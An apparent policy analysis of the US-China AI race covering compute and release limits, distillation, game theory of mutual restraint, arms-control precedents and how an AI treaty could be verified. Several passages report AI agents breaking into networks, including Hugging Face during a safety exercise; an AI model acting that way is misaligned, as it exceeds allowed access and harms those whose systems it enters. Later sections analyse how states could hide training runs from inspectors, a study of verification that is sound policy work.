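Parrack thinks the United States could limit the compute that labs use for research, and keep using AI everywhere else, without falling behind China. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research, while the United States has nine units. American labs could match China's research with half a unit, leaving 8.5 units to run AI for businesses and the military. China would have half a unit left, so the United States could run 17 times as much AI.

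This is a good argument if the two countries' models are about equally capable. It is less reassuring if China's models become better, because nine weaker AI systems guarding a network might not stop one stronger system from breaking in.

Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its compute in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate, which would make the nine-to-one ratio misleading. But according to Hindustan Times, individual American technology giants have a larger number of advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined, so even a pooled Chinese project might not have the most compute.

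Parrack also suggests that pacing might slow overall progress only a little, or not at all. After its agents' break-ins, OpenAI lost weeks or months to pauses and a cancelled release, which steadier development might have avoided. This is possible, but a limit would have to prevent a lot of accidents to save as much time as it took. Pacing might also give companies time to improve their security. Parrack cites a RAND report which found that frontier labs were not on track to protect themselves from a hostile state. A spy who stole a finished American model could erase the US lead in a day, however quickly the United States had been developing AI.

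Limits on automated AI research are riskier than limits on compute. All the estimates so far come from a period when people did most of the research. Parrack's figures suggest that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast if both sides have equally capable models. But if only one side let AI do the research, it could speed up much more. For example, if Chinese research became ten times as fast while American research stayed at its old pace, China would gain nine months on the United States every month, and a seven-month lead would last about three and a half weeks.

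IFP finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but says it is much less clear how much this would accelerate AI. China would also need a model good enough to do the research and enough chips to run many copies of it. A sudden Chinese jump is therefore unlikely in the near future, but an American ban would become more dangerous as Chinese models improved.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a narrower approach, in which the government would decide in advance what level of automated research was too dangerous. AI companies that reached that level would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would reduce the US lead less than a general limit would. Even so, Fist and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh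 the downsides, partly because a government could carry it out badly.

### Delays before release

The government could instead let American labs keep building new models but require them to delay releases. ChinaTalk argues that this would reduce the American lead only slightly and might even increase it. If American labs held each model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from. Chinese labs would also seem closer to the frontier than they were, because the public would see only older American models. American companies would lose some sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all those customers would switch to Chinese models.

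But a release delay would do much less to prevent a loss of control, because the labs' internal models would keep getting more capable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a safety exercise, so a release delay would not have stopped them. A delay is more useful against misuse by customers. It also gives engineers time to find faults before millions of people depend on a model.

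### If China can no longer copy

American companies have recently made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new barriers have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects people to find ways around them. OpenAI says its testers used to succeed in 54% of their attempts to recover a model's hidden reasoning, and now succeed in less than 1%.

Chinese labs still have other sources. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Even if a company hides its model's reasoning, customers can still see the code the model writes for them. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese labs have copied the most in coding and are closest to the frontier there. There is also some doubt about how much they depended on distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for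 Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the campaigns that Anthropic uncovered "very mixed".

If the barriers did work, the American lead would grow towards 13 months, giving the United States more room to slow down. But China would no longer depend on new American models, so an American slowdown wouldn't slow China much. On IFP's figures, the first effect is larger. Without any distillation, the United States could halve its compute and still lead by 9.75 months, more than it does now. However, delaying releases would lose most of its strategic value, because it would no longer keep anything useful from Chinese labs.

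Cutting off the copying could also eventually make China a stronger competitor. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly did so partly to avoid trouble with the White House, and partly because he believed that copying Claude could help ByteDance catch up but would rarely help it overtake. If other Chinese labs are forced to the same conclusion, they may fall behind at first and then do more original work. This would matter most if superintelligence were a decade or more away.

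### Safety rules cost much less than a slowdown

People often object that any AI safety law would help China. Alexander tested this claim in 2025 by estimating what the laws then under discussion would cost. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

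He estimates that the tests might cost $25 million, about 0.1% of the price of a $25 billion training run. People who worked at AI labs told him that delays and paperwork could bring the total to 1%, and he allows another 1% for future rules on outside audits and chip tracking. A country with ten times China's compute would then have about 9.8 times as much in practice. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would shorten its lead by about three days.

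By comparison, Alexander cites an IFP projection that chip smuggling could reduce America's advantage in new compute for 2026 from 31-fold to tenfold. By the same calculation, this would shorten America's lead by about five months, more than 50 times as much as the safety rules would. Concern about China is therefore a much stronger reason to oppose chip smuggling than to oppose safety rules.

Alexander is right about the laws he discusses, but his argument doesn't show that every safety rule would slow developers only a little. The delay a rule causes matters as well as its price. An audit that cost almost nothing but held up each training run for three months could set developers back by up to three months. Alexander says that much stricter rules could matter, especially if China solves its chip shortage in the 2030s.

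### How big a lead would be enough?

Qian doubts that any lead would satisfy those who want to get further ahead before slowing down. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that stricter controls on China would make the United States more comfortable pacing its AI development. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, none of them had a clear answer. She concludes that many Americans fear hidden Chinese advantages, so better test results alone won't reassure them.

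Talent is one of these supposed advantages. Some well-known researchers have moved back to China, including the head of Moonshot AI. But of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian also reports that Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

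China's plentiful electricity is another supposed advantage, but a slowdown of a year or two wouldn't by itself provide the chips to use it.

China's huge population and surveillance system may not give its labs the advantage in training data that some people claim. AI models first learn from text on the internet, where only about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese, and Chinese platforms rarely share their data with each other. Raw data also matters less than it used to. Qian cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic used 67% of their combined compute for this first stage of training in early 2024 and will use only 7% for it by late 2026. More of their compute now goes to later training, which needs carefully designed tasks. Chinese labs still buy many of these tasks, and the industry that makes them is much younger in China.

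Qian's evidence is good reason to doubt that China would suddenly speed up if America paused. Wanting a bigger lead may still be rational, since nobody knows how much time safety research needs. But a government that says it will slow down once it is far enough ahead should say how far that is. Anthropic has at least given a number, calling for a lead of 12 to 24 months, but reaching that lead wouldn't oblige anyone to slow down.

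### The danger of a smaller lead

David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". But as 80,000 Hours points out, he also pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales abroad, which makes his concern about months harder to trust. Other people who fear a slowdown have a better argument, which doesn't depend on China taking the lead.

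The argument against slowing down now builds on Aschenbrenner's warning in Situational Awareness about a close race. A country that slows down today may have only three months of its lead left when it reaches the most dangerous stage of development, and would then be under great pressure to rush through it. On this view, the United States should save its lead for that stage.

That could be right if current models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Amodei thought so in 2023, but he now believes today's models are capable enough to make the extra time valuable. American companies also might not use the lead for safety later, when the commercial rewards for speed could be even greater.

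The United States could reduce the risk by making its limits temporary. A limit on research compute leaves the chips in place, so the government could lift it if Chinese models came within, say, three months of American ones. Chinese labs usually release their models soon after finishing them, so the government would normally know in time. It might not if China had automated its research in secret, because at ten times the old American pace, Chinese labs would make up the last three months in about ten days.

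## When is it rational for both rivals to hold back?

Holding back is rational for both countries if each believes that racing alone would be too dangerous and is confident enough that the other won't race. If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, a country does better by holding back when its rival does too. People who call the race unavoidable usually assume instead that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to some arms limits for years despite deep distrust, mostly when cheating was easy to spot and brought little benefit.

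### Two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Police question two suspects separately, and each can get a shorter sentence by betraying his partner, whatever the partner does. So both talk, and they spend longer in prison than if neither had.

The stag hunt, which game theorists also call an assurance game, comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so nobody wants to leave while the others stay. But a hunter who suspects that someone else will leave should chase a rabbit too, because otherwise he may eat nothing.

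In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a player who expects the other to race should race too. If a player is sure the other will hold back, racing is still the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to hold back gives little assurance. In a stag hunt, holding back is the better response, so mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium, although mutual racing is one as well.

### A worked example

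Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to a country, sharing the benefits 0.8, losing 0.2 and a catastrophe 0. If both countries hold back, they share the benefits and the chance of a catastrophe is 5%. Each can expect

0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

If both race, the chance of a catastrophe is 50%, and each is equally likely to win. Each can expect

0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30.

If only one country races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability r. The racing country can expect 1 − r, and the other 0.2 × (1 − r). The best choice depends on r:

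| Risk if one races alone | A country's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 10% | Hold back | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| r = 10% | Race | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| r = 30% | Hold back | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| r = 30% | Race | 0.70 | 0.30 |

When r is 10%, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When r is 30%, it is a stag hunt, because a country does better by holding back if it trusts its rival to do the same. The change comes at r = 24%, where racing alone and holding back together are both worth 0.76.

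Even at 30%, each country needs a lot of trust. If p is the probability that the other holds back, holding back is the better choice when

0.76p + 0.14(1 − p) > 0.70p + 0.30(1 − p),

which means that p must be above about 73%. If r were 50%, p would only have to be above 43%. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore make up for some lack of trust.

### How dangerous does racing have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, makes the same argument more generally. Let W be how much better winning is than mutual restraint, and D how much worse a catastrophe is. Racing alone is a bad bet when the chance of a catastrophe is above

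W ÷ (W + D).

In the worked example, the threshold is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.76), or 24%. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety concerns, who had claimed that restraint makes sense only if the risk is well above 50%. He would be right only if a country had more to gain from winning than to lose from a catastrophe.

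The threshold depends on what a country could gain by racing alone, so showing that a mutual race would be terrible isn't enough. *Against racing to AGI* begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and racing alone is worth 4. It first lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to account for the risk of disaster. That gives both sides a stronger reason to want a deal, but each would still gain by breaking it.

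*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage should also expect a race for it to be extremely dangerous. That would make the race a stag hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. This is a good reply to people who emphasise the power of superintelligence and ignore the danger of losing control of it. But the paper goes too far in suggesting that any non-negligible risk is enough to make the race a stag hunt. A 10% risk is hardly negligible, yet racing is still the better choice in the worked example. The paper's own illustration values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, racing together at 1 and holding back alone at 0. With those payoffs, a country would need to be only about 11% sure that its rival would hold back for restraint to be the better choice, so the conclusion depends mostly on the choice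 of numbers.

If the risk is very low, the rivals may face no dilemma. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, two players who always chose Safe could expect a payoff of 59 each, while two who always chose Unsafe could each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback. When the maximum risk was 10%, that came to about 61, so both did better by choosing Unsafe. Leaders who think the danger is that small have no reason to want an agreement.

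Leaders' decisions depend on how large they believe the risk is, whether or not they are right. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, according to the philosophy teacher's post, but President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over a hoax. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that fear of losing control is growing. It cites a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The institute campaigns for a ban and employs two of the paper's authors, though the paper says a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the result. Public fear may influence politicians, but it is poor evidence of what decision-makers in Washington or Beijing believe.

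### What the example leaves out

In the worked example, both countries agree about r. If they disagree, a low estimate by one country is enough to prevent restraint, even if the other's estimate is high. Suppose China thinks r is 30% and the United States thinks it is 10%. The United States will race whatever China does, and if China knows this, it should race too.

The real race also involves several companies, which makes it more likely that at least one developer will think racing alone is worth the risk. If each developer has an independent 80% chance of thinking that racing alone is too dangerous, the chance that all of them think so is 64% with two developers but only 26% with six. Governments can avoid this problem by imposing the same limits on all their companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games in which companies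 could start racing without any state taking part, especially when governments left them alone and ignored the risks.

The two countries are not in equal positions either. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Close races are again the most dangerous. But when one state is well ahead, it may pause because it expects to stay in front, while the other races because it sees a chance to overtake. This could happen if the United States paused and China thought the risk was low.

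*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that a prisoner's dilemma can become more like a stag hunt when the players expect to meet again, because each can punish the other for cheating. Suppose the example's numbers described a one-year contest, after which both countries could start afresh. With r = 10%, a country that cheated would gain 0.14 in the first year (0.90 − 0.76) but lose 0.46 in every later year of mutual racing (0.76 − 0.30). But a race to superintelligence might have no second year, since the winner might be able to stop the loser from competing again.

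*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a contest between two AI firms that continues indefinitely unless there is a disaster. The firms can change speed at any moment, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI is more capable than safety research can handle. Both firms race if the danger is low, and self-interest alone makes them slow down if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

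The formula gives a rough idea of how large the risk must be. Suppose that racing would make both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and that safety research moves half as fast as AI development could. If the firms kept pace with safety research, their profits would grow by 10% a year. Racing adds ten percentage points of growth, so both firms are better off slowing down together if racing brings more than about a 10% risk of disaster each year. Even then, the arrangement may not be stable, because one firm might still gain by breaking it.

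Secrecy makes it more tempting to break an agreement to hold back. If a firm can hide its new models for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. American companies already use their best models internally for months before release, so an agreement that covered only public models would leave a lot of room to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

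### Can a country protect itself without threatening its rival?

A country can more easily hold back if it could survive being cheated, as Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. It can wait to see what its rival does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign. In the worked example with r = 30%, suppose losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0.2, perhaps because the winner could be relied on to share the benefits. Each country would then need to be only about 29% sure that the other would hold back, instead of 73%.

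Jervis then asks two questions about military technology. Is it easier to attack or to defend? And can a rival tell defensive preparations from offensive ones? Together they give four possible situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look the same** | Most dangerous, with arms races and pressure to strike first | Tense, but both sides can often feel safe enough |
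| **Preparations look different** | Aggression is possible, but there is some warning | Safest |

Whether rivals hold back also depends on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence. Before 1914, European leaders thought that attackers had a big advantage, so they hurried to strike once war seemed likely. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured defenders. Jervis argues that leaders who had understood this could have stayed behind their defences without alarming each other.

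Nuclear weapons work like a strong defence because an attacker can expect devastating retaliation. As long as that is true, a country could discover that its rival had secretly built better AI and still have time to respond. But if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power within months, waiting might be fatal. The balance between attack and defence is less clear in cyberspace, because a model that finds software flaws helps attackers break in but also helps defenders fix those flaws first.

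Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that can find security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and a data centre used for medical research can also train a model for cyberattacks. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to recognise, because it would need the largest data centres and the rest of the economy wouldn't yet depend on it. That may be true of a dedicated government project, but it is much less true of American companies, which sell their frontier models to the public.

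For now, AI seems closest to Jervis's tense but manageable situation, where defence has the advantage but preparing to defend looks the same as preparing to attack. He thought most of history had been like this. Some steps would still make one side safer without threatening the other, such as securing AI models against theft or protecting power grids from hackers. A country can also gain from its rival's security. Around 1960, some American analysts thought the United States and the Soviet Union would both be safer if the Soviets protected their missiles better. Similarly, the United States would benefit if China felt sure that its nuclear weapons could survive an AI-assisted attack, because China would then have less reason to panic about falling behind.

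### Missile defences: the ABM Treaty and SALT I

In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told American leaders that he saw nothing wrong with defending people against missiles. The Americans worried that a country with good missile defences might think it could attack and survive the retaliation, so its rival would build more missiles to get through. Soviet leaders gradually came to a similar view, partly through contacts between scientists. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each only two small defensive sites, later reduced to one. The SALT I interim agreement, signed the same day, froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years.

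These limits were acceptable because both sides could still retaliate, and missile defences were expensive and didn't work very well. A few hidden launchers would have made little difference. Each side checked the other with satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 the Americans spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

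The ABM Treaty survived this cheating but ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against countries such as North Korea. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union added thousands of warheads during the 1970s by putting several on each missile. An AI agreement that limited only chips could fail in the same way if developers found other routes to more capable models.

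### A ban without inspections: the Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal, and they didn't want to encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction. This made it easy for the United States to support the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling them.

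The convention had no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly expanded its programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

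Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991. If his superiors believed the same, they were in a stag hunt with no assurance that the other side was holding back, and inspections might have removed one reason for the programme, though they might have wanted the weapons anyway. The convention is still in force but still has no routine inspections. It is a worrying precedent for AI, which, like biological research, has peaceful and military uses that look much alike.

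### Inspectors at the factory gate: the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles, which could hit any capital in Western Europe. From 1983 the United States responded with its own missiles in Europe, including the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet targets in about ten minutes. Leaders on both sides would have had very little time to check a false alarm. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them.

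Both countries could accept this because they kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending, and he agreed to much closer inspection than earlier Soviet leaders had. Inspectors visited bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. They also monitored the gates of one factory in each country for 13 years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked very similar to that of the SS-20, and American inspectors could measure and X-ray what came out. With enough access, the two countries could control a weapon that was hard to tell from a legal one.

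Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build large numbers of the missiles the treaty banned. A US-China agreement on AI would have a similar weakness if developers in a third country came close to the frontier.

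## What could an agreement limit, and could each side check the other?

The United States and China could agree on anything from sharing accident reports to banning superintelligence. Each could probably detect a very large secret data centre in the other's territory, but small ones are much harder to find. It is also hard to tell what the chips in a known data centre are doing without learning the owner's secrets, and most of the technology needed to do this isn't ready.

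### What the two countries could limit

The mildest option is to share reports of incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign company's network. Washington and Beijing have already agreed to set up a channel for this. Sharing reports doesn't slow AI development, but it could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. However, a government can choose not to report an incident that embarrasses it.

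The two countries could also require the same safety tests. For example, both might require companies to test whether a frontier model helps people make biological weapons before releasing it widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the difficulty of verification lies in identifying which models a developer has actually trained and used. If the other country can't identify them, a developer could submit a safe model for testing and release a different one.

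Limits on automated AI research would go further by restricting what companies do with models they already have. They would also be unusually hard to check, because an AI agent that writes software for a bank can run on the same chips as one that writes software for training better AI.

A cap on training compute is stricter in some ways but easier to measure. It limits the number of operations, or simple calculations, that chips can perform to train a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such an agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four later proposals, which would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to make a model dangerous.

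The strictest option is to halt progress towards superintelligence. This would require a low cap on compute and restrictions on research, since developers could otherwise keep improving their models by finding better methods.

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

One of the most detailed plans for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

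| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve |
| Training a model with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Adding more than 10²³ operations of training to an existing model | Banned |
| Keeping a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |
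| Research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | Banned or monitored |

Some companies had already trained models with more computation than the limit allows. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could still use existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars.

Each country would have 120 days to list its groups of chips above the 16-chip limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Those 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours, so occasional visits to large sites would be useless and inspectors would have to monitor them all the time.

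A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the country being inspected would have to give access within 24 hours of approval. But a council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve the inspection unanimously. Each country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, although doing so would look very suspicious. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar weakness.

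A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand extra monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet want such an agreement, and that it would make the United States give up its lead. Their proposal makes sense only if the danger of building superintelligence soon is very large.

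### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues break verification into four questions:

1. Did the developer train and use its declared models in the way it claims?
2. Do those models follow the rules?
3. Is the developer using its declared data centres for anything else?
4. Does it have any data centres that it hasn't declared?

A country that wants to cheat has to evade only one of these checks, so an agreement is about as reliable as its weakest check. Even perfect monitoring of every known data centre would offer little protection if a rival had a large secret one.

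### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Inspectors could start by counting chips. It helps that TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. If inspectors recorded each new chip at the factory, they could later check that it had arrived at a declared data centre.

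Existing chips are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million, which is a small share of the total but enough for several large secret projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

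The next step is to visit the data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable by governments now, but labour-intensive. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but can't tell what the chips are computing by looking at them.

Governments could practise some of these checks before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls as a test. For example, an auditor could direct a live video tour of a foreign data centre to confirm that its American chips were still there. The paper describes this method as relatively established but relatively invasive.

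### Finding out what the chips are doing

AI chips could help each side check the other. Some already have a security feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties combine secret information without showing it to each other. Suppose Chinese inspectors wanted to test whether an American model could help someone make a biological weapon. The American company would supply the encrypted model, the inspectors would supply encrypted questions, and the chip would reveal only whether the model passed.

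Nvidia and Huawei have developed or announced versions of this technology, and Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could defeat the current versions. China would also have to trust that Nvidia hadn't hidden a way to falsify the results, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei.

Inspectors could instead attach their own devices to the chips. A network tap would record the data passing between chips, and a secure computer could compare it with the work the company had declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic only where a data centre connects to the outside world. Inspectors would then monitor one connection instead of thousands of chips, but they would still need a way to interpret the recordings.

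Power meters would give a rougher check. If a company claimed its chips were idle while they were using as much electricity as they do during training, inspectors would know something was wrong. Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the company's declared work to see whether they got the same results.

### Asking people and spying

A large secret project needs researchers, technicians and builders, and any of them might report it. If 200 people knew about a project and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is

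1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

This is probably too optimistic, because a government would choose loyal people and threaten them with prison if they talked. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme and kept its scale secret for years. The MIRI draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might help those who could get out of the country.

Each side would also keep using its spies, hackers and satellites. Intelligence agencies could check a rival's claims without its permission, but would struggle to convince other countries of their findings without revealing their sources.

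The methods have different strengths:

| Method | What it can detect | What secrets it could expose | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Chips missing from declared sites | Who owns chips and how many | Partly |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared or missing equipment | Layout and security of the site | Yes, but it needs many inspectors |
| Security features in chips | What the chips compute | The model itself, if the security fails | Early versions exist but aren't secure enough |
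| Network taps | Data that doesn't match the declared work | The model or customers' data, if the security fails | No |
| Power meters and reruns | Work the company hasn't declared | Some code and data, during reruns | No reliable system yet |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Anything else the staff know | Yes, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Intelligence gathering | Hidden sites and secret plans | Anything the spies find | Yes, but its reliability is unclear |

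Baker and colleagues think that several of these methods together could eventually give each side strong evidence that the other was complying. This is plausible because a side that faked its power readings might still be exposed by an employee. But their conclusion depends on unfinished research, and it covers only projects that use thousands of chips.

### Could a country hide a training run?

Suppose an agreement bans training above 10²⁶ operations, about 25 times what R1 took, and a government secretly breaks the rule. Assume that each of its chips can do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that it wants to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. It needs

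10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts (MW).

But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the compute needed falls to a third each year. If that continued, the same secret project would shrink quickly:

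| Start of training | Operations needed | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| In one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| In two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| In three years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |

Satellites can usually find data centres that use more than about 10 MW, because these often have cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that found every data centre above 10 MW in a sample of satellite images but none of the smaller ones. The secret project would use less than 10 MW after about 16 months, and by the third year it could use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel.

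The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. A government could put it inside an aluminium smelter, which already uses a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a country could hide chips under the sea, and how their heat and noise might reveal them.

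A government could also train more slowly. If it took a year instead of 90 days, it would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 MW at today's efficiency. It would have to keep the secret for longer, but it might not need a conspicuous building.

### Why a fixed cap doesn't stay fixed

A fixed cap gets weaker even if everyone obeys it. After two years of the same progress, a developer could use just under 10²⁶ operations to train a model as capable as one that would take nine times as much compute today. To keep capabilities where they are, the cap would have to fall to about 10²⁵. Inspectors would then have to find projects as small as 5 MW.

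If restricting research meant that the compute needed fell by only a third each year, the secret project would still need about 14,000 chips and 20 MW after two years. This is the best argument for including research in an agreement, even though doing so would limit scientific freedom. Without research restrictions, a compute cap may be hard to verify within a few years.

Satellites can't reliably find some sites that are large enough to break MIRI's limit. About 320 of the chips in this example could perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days while using less than half a megawatt. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on sales records, compulsory declarations and informants to find smaller sites. A low cap leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but it also makes cheating easier to hide.

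Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can last indefinitely. They think verification could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before similar ones spread. This aim is more modest than stopping superintelligence for decades, and the evidence about verification supports it better. But it will satisfy only people who think a few years would be enough.

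### China's chips and other countries

Chips are easiest to count when TSMC makes them, but China is building its own chip industry, and American companies' sales records can't show how many chips Huawei has made. Scher and colleagues propose putting inspectors in chip factories everywhere and halting production wherever the inspectors can't monitor it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret factory for frontier AI chips isn't currently feasible because it would have to be so large and complex. If so, hidden factories are less of a worry, but China would still have to let foreign inspectors into its known ones after years of American attempts to hold its chipmakers back.

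An agreement between only the US and China could also let a third country catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that another country would reach the current frontier within a couple of years. They propose giving countries that join access to monitored AI chips and denying chips to those that refuse. This could work for a while because the chip supply chain is so concentrated. It would work less well if many countries already had large stocks of chips, so delay makes a global agreement harder.

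Taiwan would need special treatment, because neither China nor the United States recognises it as a state. A useful precedent is that international inspectors already visit Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Research and the use of existing models

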